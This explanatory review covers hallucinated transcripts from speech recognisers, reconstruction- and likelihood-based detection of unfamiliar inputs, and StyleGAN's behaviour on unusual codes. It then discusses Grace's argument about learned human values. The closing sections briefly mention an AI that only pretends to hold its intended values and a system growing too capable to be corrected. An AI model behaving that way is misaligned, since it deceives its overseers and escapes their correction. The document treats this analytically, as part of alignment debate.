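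His preferred version transcribed 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8 percent for the original. Its counterpart trained without the phrase recordings transcribed 51.1 percent, but it produced words for only 15.0 percent of real recordings without voices, compared with 47.8 percent for the preferred version. In this pair, the phrase recordings therefore improved transcription of the phrases but also increased invented text. They also reduced the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77 to 47 percent, so adding more ordinary speech might have had a similar effect. The test phrases came from the same collection of synthetic speech as the training phrases, so the gain may be smaller for human voices.

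### Recognisers in 2026

Zolkepli reports that large-v3 is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In his tests, the model produced words for 97.0 percent of music clips and 89.9 percent of other non-speech sounds. How often this matters depends on the recordings. When he searched for invented words or long repetitions, he found them in 54.7 percent of AudioSet clips but only 0.41 percent of clips from a podcast and YouTube collection whose makers had cut the clips to contain speech.

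Some services also leave out the usual safeguards. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, doesn't offer Whisper's no-speech threshold. Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* service has the threshold but leaves voice detection off by default.

Speech recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. For *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues tested four Whisper models and three from Nvidia on 3,611 difficult clips from company earnings calls. Human annotators found invented text in 21 to 44 percent of transcripts, depending on the model. All seven models shared thirteen invented words and phrases, including "thank you", "okay" and "you". The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates are much higher than a user would normally encounter.

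Newer recognisers from other companies also produce text for noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, reports rates of this on noise-only files of 25.2 percent for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, 29.3 percent for FunASR, and 4.5 percent for its own model. The paper describes the comparison models as "standard fine-tuned models", so the rates may not apply to the companies' released versions. On recordings with speech, *NIM4-ASR* (2026) gives rates below 0.4 percent for a version of Qwen3-ASR. A recogniser can therefore do very well on ordinary speech tests and still fail often on noise.

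OpenAI now offers newer models as replacements for Whisper. In an internal test with background noise and silence, OpenAI found that its December 2025 transcription model produced about 90 percent fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2, but the announcement gives no absolute rate. In July 2026 the company released GPT-Transcribe. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that the model had a word error rate of 3.31 percent in a benchmark. Word error rate can't measure how the model handles a silent recording, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, which is zero in such a recording.

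## Telling from the reconstruction that an input was noise

An autoencoder's output is easier to check than a transcript because it has the same form as the input. A program can compare the two and reject any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. This works well for static but can fail badly for unfamiliar images that are simple or smooth. It can't be done for a decoder that receives only a code, because there is no original to compare with the output.

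### The error on static

Suppose an autoencoder receives an image of 784 pixels, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and returns a picture that doesn't depend on the details of the noise. If that picture is a flat mid-grey, each pixel adds 1/12 to the expected squared error, for a total of 65. A black or white pixel adds 1/3, so an all-black picture and a crisp black-and-white digit both total 261. These totals vary little between noise images, with standard deviations of about 2 for the grey picture and 8 for the others.

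Digits have much smaller errors than uniform static. The largest error among Michelucci's 10,000 test digits was 0.022, or about 17 for the whole image if that figure is an average per pixel. His network's 64-number code could retain some of the static, but in a linear network this would only lower the static's error from 65 to about 60. A threshold of 20 would therefore accept all the test digits and reject uniform static.

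Faint noise is harder to reject. For the mostly dark Beta set in the MNIST experiment, a flat output of the right brightness would give an error of only 14. A typical digit would give an error of about 80, so the threshold would still reject noise that the network reconstructed as a digit. Agarwala and colleagues also report that their networks' errors were small only for digits, but they don't give the values.

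### Simple images with small errors

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) tested this kind of detector on several sorts of unfamiliar image in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means the detector nearly always scores the familiar image higher. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the authors' own method, the normalised autoencoder, in the last column.

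| Unfamiliar images | Plain autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flat grey pictures | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.650 | 0.819 |
| CelebA faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |

The plain autoencoder rebuilt flat grey pictures better than CIFAR-10 photographs in 99.4 percent of comparisons. A flat picture takes only one number to describe, while a photograph contains more detail than the code can hold. The error therefore depends on both how detailed an image is and how unfamiliar it is. Rejecting images with unusually small errors would catch the grey pictures, but the program would also have to reject large errors to catch static.

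The same problem occurs with digits. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on a single digit. A network trained on zeros, with 16-number codes, rebuilt some other digits better than at least 48 percent of the test zeros.

Longer codes can make reconstruction error less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For networks trained on the digit 2, the AUC of the reconstruction error fell from 0.900 with 4-number codes to 0.696 with 64-number codes, because the longer code let the network copy other digits too.

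Denouden and colleagues therefore also measured the Mahalanobis distance from an image's code to the average training code. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers in the code. They divided this distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar digits, then added the two. For the 2s with 64-number codes, this raised the AUC to 0.937. With the code length that had worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score improved the AUC for eight of the ten digits but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. Measuring distance this way treats the training codes as one cluster around an average, which is more plausible for a single digit than for all ten.

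#### Perfect reconstructions far from the data

An input can be very far from the training data and still have no reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders. If all the training points lie on the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2), a linear autoencoder that reproduces them also reproduces (1000, 1000).

They found a similar failure in a convolutional autoencoder with two-number codes, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes and put each decoded picture back through the network. One picture, which resembled none of the three digits, had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. (Both figures are probably sums over all the pixels, since an average could not exceed 1.) In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had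 an error of 0.022, and the smallest error on a training image was 1.61.

Bouman and Heskes searched for these pictures, so the results don't show how often a user would encounter one. The pictures also had an advantage over real digits, because they came from the decoder and so were already in its range. How easy such a region was to find depended on the training seed and the choice of digits, and in some runs the region disappeared after one epoch and came back after the next. A test of one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to another with the same design.

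### Training a network to rebuild unfamiliar images badly

Ordinary training lowers the error on familiar images but puts no limit on how well the network may rebuild others. Yoon and colleagues add such a limit by turning the reconstruction error l(x) into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is the integral of exp(−l(x)/T) over all possible images. An image with a small error has a high density. Since the density must integrate to 1, the network can't give a high density to every image. Training minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training images, which equals the average of l(x)/T plus log Ω.

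Computing Ω directly is impractical, but training needs only its gradient, which the program can estimate from images drawn from p. It finds these images in several steps:

1. It starts with a random code and repeatedly adjusts it, with some added noise, towards codes whose decoded pictures the network rebuilds well.
2. It decodes the result and makes similar noisy adjustments to the pixels.
3. It changes the weights to lower the error on training images and raise it on the pictures it has just found.

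Training makes the network better at rebuilding the training images and worse at rebuilding other pictures, which are found by searching for ones it already rebuilds well. If the network can rebuild flat grey pictures, for example, the search should find some, and training then makes the network rebuild them less well. The two changes cancel once the pictures found by the search have the same distribution as the training images.

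In a second test, Yoon and colleagues trained their network on MNIST with one digit left out, then checked whether it could detect that digit. Averaged over the ten digits, the AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.677 for a plain autoencoder. The digit 1 improved most, from 0.131 to 0.919, probably because a plain autoencoder can build a 1 from strokes of the other digits.

The improvement depends on the search method. A standard method that starts from training images instead of random codes averaged only 0.679, because it stayed too close to the data to find distant pictures with small errors. The team also chose the settings using a separate set of unfamiliar images, which a user may not have.

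### When likelihood gives the wrong order

Some generative models can compute a likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to an input. Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood can fail, because Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that such models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) confirmed this for continuous normalising flows, recent models that turn Gaussian noise into images through a reversible map. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUC of only 0.105, while a flow trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC of 0.980.

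Noise was again easy to detect. When Bomatter and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, likelihood detected the change with an AUC of 1.00, but the AUC was 0.20 for blurred photographs and 0.19 for those with altered contrast. Images with less detail received higher likelihoods, much as they had smaller errors in the plain autoencoder.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Nalisnick's group pointed out that the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability, as at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Others blamed errors in the trained models, or local features such as texture, which different image collections share and which can dominate the likelihood.

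The explanations led to several remedies:

- **Typicality**, from Nalisnick's group, rejects likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low.
- **Input complexity**, from Serrà and colleagues, corrects the likelihood for how small a file the image compresses to, so a simple picture gets less credit.
- **Likelihood regret**, from Xiao and colleagues, retrains the model briefly on the one image under test and measures how much the likelihood improves. A large improvement suggests that the original model had not learned that kind of image. The drawback is the extra training for every input.
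- **Hierarchical variational autoencoders**, which Havtorn and colleagues studied, have several levels of code. The aim is to rely less on the local features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

Bomatter and colleagues retested the first two on their flows, alongside a new method of their own.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | Input complexity | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
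| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Both older remedies fixed the best-known failure, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on house numbers. But the complexity correction did worse than the plain likelihood when the model was trained on faces, so success on one pair of datasets is poor evidence that a detector works in general.

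### Newer detectors

The new method in the table runs the flow backwards, from the image to a noise picture with as many numbers as the image. If the image is familiar, those numbers should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The method checks whether they follow that Gaussian and whether nearby numbers are related. A user can set the false alarm rate using only familiar images.

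The method is weak on plain backgrounds, which the flow often fails to turn into proper noise even in familiar photographs. It also did slightly worse than likelihood on photographs with added Gaussian noise, with an AUC of 0.91. Across all 19 kinds of damage tested, however, its AUC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses a diffusion model instead. It adds noise to the test image, lets the model remove it, and measures the error. It combines this error with a measure of how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds to small changes in the noisy image.

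The training set of two single-number images, −1 and 1, shows why the error alone isn't enough to identify an unfamiliar input, such as 0. With noise of strength σ = 3, the ideal denoiser's output is usually close to 0, because either training value could have produced the noisy input. The average squared error is then about 0.90 for the familiar values and 0.09 for the unfamiliar one. At σ = 0.3, the unfamiliar value has the larger error, about 0.77 compared with 0.001 for the familiar values.

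The denoiser's output changes fastest when its input is near 0, halfway between the training values. Javid and colleagues prove that when the data lie on two parallel sheets, a related measure of sensitivity is higher on average for unfamiliar points midway between the sheets than for familiar ones, at every noise level. In the example above, the difference is only about 1 percent at σ = 3, which would be easy to miss in a real network. DUO measures sensitivity at low to intermediate noise levels.

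DUO had an average AUC of 0.897 over twelve pairs of image collections. The best earlier method in the comparison, EigenScore, averaged 0.838, and a detector that used only a diffusion model's reconstruction error averaged 0.817. DUO still did little better than guessing on some pairs. Its AUC was 0.544 for faces when the model had trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

These are the strongest recent results, but both teams ran their own comparisons, and the scores can depend on how they resized the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose AUC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the sharper images instead of enlarging the blurrier ones, apparently because it had been detecting blur. Comparing the published scores of the two 2026 methods therefore can't show which is better. According to *When Does Unsupervised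 Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), researchers still don't understand well enough when autoencoder detectors are reliable.

### Random codes have no original

When a user decodes a random code, there is no input image to compare with the result. If the encoder is available, the user can encode the result, decode it again and measure how much it changes. But Bouman and Heskes ran this test on their grid of codes, and the picture that resembled none of the training digits passed easily.

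Another possible check is the code's length, meaning its Euclidean norm. A standard Gaussian code of 100 numbers has a length of about 10, so a code of 100 eights, with length 80, is clearly wrong. A code with one 10 and 99 zeros has an ordinary length, but testing the distribution of its values would catch it. Bomatter and colleagues tested this kind of check on codes that came from images, not on random codes meant for a decoder. Their codes contained 3,072 numbers, and such a test would have little power on a code of two or twenty numbers. It also can't detect holes, because a code in a hole can still be an ordinary Gaussian draw.

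Measuring a code's distance from the training codes could help detect some of those holes. Denouden and colleagues tested distance only on the codes of real digits, but Rosca's team and Bauer and Mnih found that codes the encoder rarely produces tend to decode into poorer images. Bad codes that lie between two groups of good ones, such as the code for the blend of 0 and 1, may be too close to the training codes to detect this way. The paths that codes follow under repeated encoding and decoding offer another signal, and the Jacobian's eigenvalues might too.

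#### Disagreement between training seeds

In the MNIST experiment, networks trained from two different seeds produced different characters from static, which suggests comparing the outputs of separately trained networks. For complete autoencoders, this comparison reveals little that the reconstruction error doesn't. If two networks each return a picture within distance r of the input, their pictures are at most 2r apart, so a large disagreement means at least one network has a large error. If both networks reconstruct a flat grey picture well, their outputs will also be similar, so the comparison won't detect the problem either.

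Disagreement between models could be more useful for a decoder, which has no reconstruction error. The decoders would need to share one encoder so that they learn to decode the same codes, because two good decoders trained separately can turn the same code into different images. Decoders that share an encoder should agree on codes like those in training and might disagree on other codes.

Bomatter and colleagues tested disagreement between models' likelihoods rather than their outputs. They trained five flows from different starting weights and scored each image by its average likelihood minus the variance across the five, a method called WAIC. When the flows were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUC was 0.332, because the variance was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. They suggest that their flows gave much more stable likelihoods than the older models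 for which Choi and colleagues designed the method. Javid and colleagues list a score of 0.760 for WAIC on the same pair of datasets, so the result may depend heavily on the models.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting in an environment, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a detector that measures how much several networks' predictions of the next state differ. The networks all predict the same quantity, so their outputs can be compared directly, as could those of several decoders sharing an encoder.

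## Face generators as evidence in the debate about learned human values

The website thispersondoesnotexist.com shows realistic photographs of people who do not exist, each generated by a network called StyleGAN from a list of random numbers, or code. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used these faces to argue that machine learning might capture human values more faithfully than many people worried about AI had assumed. How well the faces support this argument depends partly on which codes StyleGAN receives and on what it outputs for codes it never received in training.

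### How StyleGAN turns a code into a face

In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) trained StyleGAN on 70,000 photographs of faces from Flickr. The data were unusually clean because software aligned and cropped every face, and paid workers removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo.

To make a face, a program draws a code z of 512 numbers from a standard Gaussian and normalises it. An eight-layer mapping network then turns z into a second code, w, also of 512 numbers. The part of the network that draws the picture doesn't take w as its starting point. It starts from a block of numbers that is the same for every face, and w controls each of its 18 layers by setting a scale and an offset for every feature map (a grid of values that one filter produces). If x is a feature map with mean μ and standard deviation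 σ, the layer replaces it with

s (x − μ)/σ + b,

where s and b depend on w. Each layer also receives fresh random noise, which changes details such as the placement of single hairs but not the person's identity or pose.

#### What a very long code can do

Karras and colleagues call the space of z normalised but don't give a formula. The usual method is to divide a code by the square root of its average squared value, which gives every code the same length, √512 or about 22.6. Multiplying z by ten then has no effect. A code full of eights becomes a code full of ones, which is as ordinary as any random draw because Gaussian codes are equally likely to point in any direction. So it is very hard to give StyleGAN an unfamiliar z. The only clear exception is a code of zeros, which has no direction.

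A user can get around this by choosing w directly, because StyleGAN doesn't normalise w. Even then, as the formula above shows, each layer divides out the overall size of its input, so a w that is ten times too long changes the balance between feature maps but can't make the signal grow from layer to layer. Only the last layer can pass the extra size on, because the network turns that layer's output into colours without normalising again.

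#### Truncation

Rare kinds of face are hard to learn because the training set contains few examples of them. Users can avoid the worst results by moving w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Truncation with ψ = 0.7 moves every code 30 percent of the way to the average and reduces the variance of the codes to 49 percent of its original value. *Multi-level Latent Space Structuring for Generative Control* (2022) reports that truncation makes outputs more realistic but less diverse, and it reduces the loss of diversity by accounting for clusters among the codes.

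At ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face. Karras and colleagues report that this face is similar for all their trained networks. By contrast, the characters that MNIST autoencoders made from static changed with the training seed. Negative values of ψ give an "anti-face", which often differs from the original in age, hair length, viewpoint and gender.

The paper's sample faces were generated with truncation, but its quality scores were calculated without it. If thispersondoesnotexist.com also truncates its codes, its faces look more ordinary than the full range of faces the network can produce.

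### What StyleGAN outputs for unusual codes

Karras and colleagues also ran a test that separates familiar codes from unfamiliar ones. They drew several codes and switched from one to the next partway through the 18 layers. They compared a network trained only on single codes with one trained on mixtures of two codes for 90 percent of its images. The table gives FID scores, where lower is better.

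| Codes mixed in one image | Trained on single codes | Trained mostly on mixtures of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 8.22 | 5.11 |
| 3 | 12.88 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 17.41 | 9.03 |

Scores on ordinary codes, in the first row, don't predict scores on mixtures. The two networks do equally well on ordinary codes, but the one never trained on mixtures scores much worse on mixtures of two. Training on mixtures of two codes also improved results on mixtures of three and four, which neither network had been trained on, so the benefit of wider training extended somewhat beyond the cases it covered.

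A mixture is a point in a larger code space called W+, which has a separate w for each layer (*StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation*, 2020). With 18 layers, each point consists of 9,216 numbers. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched this space for codes that reproduce a given picture. They started from the average code or a random one and adjusted it over 5,000 steps to make StyleGAN's output more like the target. They tested this on 25 pictures in five categories, using a network trained only on human faces.

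| Target picture | Average remaining error (× 10⁵) | Average distance from the average face's code |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 |

These figures are for searches that began at the average code. The face generator could output a recognisable car, from a code well over twice as far from the average as the codes for faces. Training mattered, since the same search on an untrained network gave poor copies. Allowing a separate w for each of the 18 layers also mattered, since the search failed when they all had to share one. Similarly, among the MNIST autoencoders, only those with longer codes produced shapes outside the training set.

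Even a face generator's pictures of cars carried traces of faces. When Abdal and colleagues blended the generator's codes for two different kinds of object, outlines of human faces appeared in the halfway pictures. They suspect that the early layers produce something like a face and the later layers cover it.

They also tried photographs of faces with parts removed. StyleGAN reproduced a face without a nose and didn't add one. The code for this face lay 39.20 from the average code, compared with 29.19 for the intact face. The network therefore has no general rule that a face must have a nose. It draws noses for the codes that training covered.

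### Grace's comparison

Grace was answering an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human value is fragile. He argued that if someone wrote down everything people value but left out boredom, a powerful AI might fill the future with one excellent moment repeated endlessly.

Grace replied that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks that learn faces from data don't make that kind of mistake. She wrote that almost none of the faces on the website are misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A network trained on many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about slight errors.

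Grace's claim is about which errors are typical in learned models of faces. People sometimes summarise her as saying that these models leave nothing important out, but that wording isn't hers. She supports her claim by arguing that people's values differ and that a future shaped by someone else's values needn't be a catastrophe, so what matters is whether an AI's values would be close enough. She also warns that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, a danger her comparison doesn't cover. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered her post point by point that October.

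The StyleGAN experiments support Grace's claim only for codes drawn from the training distribution. For example, a search can find a code that makes the same kind of network output a noseless face, although random samples almost never lack a nose. Faces may also be a favourable case. On photographs of cats, which vary more in pose and framing, StyleGAN's FID was 8.53, about twice its score on faces, though scores on different datasets are only roughly comparable.

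### The most face-like image

The best-known reply to Grace is that asking such a model for "the faciest possible thing" won't produce something that looks like a human face. This reply is attributed to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works. People who discussed it disagreed about what experiment the reply referred to.

One defender of Grace took it to mean the most probable code. For a Gaussian, that is the code of all zeros, and he showed that StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN, turns it into an ordinary face. The test is slightly odd because the zero code is unlike those used in training. Random codes of 512 numbers are almost never close to zero, and if the network normalises its codes, every training code lay on a sphere centred on zero. The ordinary face is therefore a small piece of evidence that the network works well on at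 least one input outside its training. But training codes surround zero on every side, and the result was probably close to the average face, so it is little evidence about codes further out.

The defender said the same would work for diffusion models, which is doubtful. When the simplified denoisers described earlier start from all zeros, they produce a washed-out average of the training images. If the training images are just the numbers −1 and 1, the result is 0, which is neither of them.

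Soares's supporters meant a different experiment, which was to find the image that gets the highest score from a network that rates faces, such as a classifier or the discriminator from adversarial training. One of them predicted that this image would look at least as strange as those from DeepDream, an early program that altered images to increase a classifier's activations, but he hadn't run the experiment.

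A discriminator would be a poor choice for this test because, at the ideal end of training, it scores all real and generated images one half and so doesn't rank faces. A classifier is a fairer choice, and the prediction has some support there. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on noise, but a search near the noise still found images that it classified with high confidence.

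The result would also depend on the search space. A search over z would probably return a face, because nearly everything StyleGAN generates from z is a face. A search over W+ could also return cars and noseless faces, and a search over pixels could return any image.

### Sampling and maximising

Grace's defenders can accept all this and still object that people generate faces by sampling from a learned distribution, as StyleGAN and diffusion models do, not by maximising a score. If a future AI chose its plans similarly, by sampling from plans that people would consider good, the strangeness of the highest-scoring image wouldn't matter.

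The critics answer that a face generator needs to produce typical faces, whereas a model of human values has to score options, including ones unlike anything in its training data, so that a system can choose between them. The harder the system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find an option that the model scores wrongly.

Suppose a learned score is accurate except for one plan in a million, which it scores higher than any good plan. A single plan drawn at random has a one in a million chance of being faulty. A program that examines ten million plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a faulty plan 99.995 percent of the time.

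Sampling can avoid this. If 1 percent of the ten million plans are good, about 100,000 good plans and 10 faulty ones will get high scores, and a random choice among them will be faulty only about once in 10,000 times. But the advantage shrinks as good plans become rarer. If only one plan in ten million is good enough, the choice will be among about one good plan and 10 faulty ones, and will usually be wrong. Sampling under a very demanding condition therefore has much the same problem as maximising. Much of the disagreement is about how unusual the plans people want from an AI will be.

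Image generators offer some encouragement here, because they can follow a text prompt and make convincing pictures of scenes that were surely never in their training data. The critics reply that such methods work by staying close to typical images, and that this limits what they can produce. Truncation, for example, removes the most unusual good faces along with the worst ones. A planner that kept to typical plans would have trouble doing anything new. As a test, one critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then steering it towards faces with a classifier. He predicted that good faces would be very difficult or impossible to get. Defenders answer that a planner could widen what counts as typical by continuing to learn from its own results, much as people do.

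### Can training make a score robust?

The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* accepts Grace's point that leaving one thing out now looks like a less likely failure. It adds that diffusion models don't leave out nostrils, and that language models put English adjectives in the right order without anyone programming the rule. It leaves open whether learned functions are robust to a search for inputs that break them.

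The essay describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which random testing missed a network's errors. They trained the network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random ones. Yet its boundary between the spheres was the wrong shape and cut through them in places, so the network misclassified some points on them. Grace's eight faces, which were not cherry-picked, are the same kind of evidence as those 10 million points.

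Adversarial training tries to fix this by searching during training for inputs that fool the network and teaching it the right answers for them. After Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this with MNIST digits, an attacker could fool their network only by making changes that a person would also notice, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues did something similar with photographs. They altered pictures by a distance of up to 30 (two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130), and the changes that fooled their networks also changed what people reported seeing. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

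The essay takes these results as a clue that robust learning may be feasible with enough computing power. It quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed on this point. Yudkowsky expected that functions learned by gradient descent would always contain "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, while Christiano thought that training larger networks on more data could probably remove them.

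The evidence is better for small changes to photographs than for values. Adversarial training requires the right answer for each altered input, and for images researchers assume that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, no such rule exists for judging unfamiliar futures, and asking people about each one would be slow. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues shows that people can be fooled too. According to the essay itself, Madry's networks remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

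### Knowing values and acting on them

Some participants think the comparison misses the problem. They take it for granted that a sufficiently capable AI will learn what people value, just as it will learn physics, because this helps it predict what people do. The hard part, in their view, is making it act on those values. They say they were making this point for years before deep learning succeeded, so a network that models faces well shouldn't change anyone's mind.

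Their opponents dispute the history. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". If labelled examples turn out to convey those boundaries fairly well, a designer may be able to use the learned category as the system's goal, which would make learning and acting less separate problems.

The strongest answer to this is that designers would need the system to understand human values well while they can still change its goals. Current models pick up many vague human concepts, but a system may not fully understand what people would endorse after long reflection until it is too capable for anyone to correct. Face generators can't help settle this. StyleGAN's training shaped its output directly, and it only generates images, so it has no separate goal that could differ from what it has learned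 about faces.
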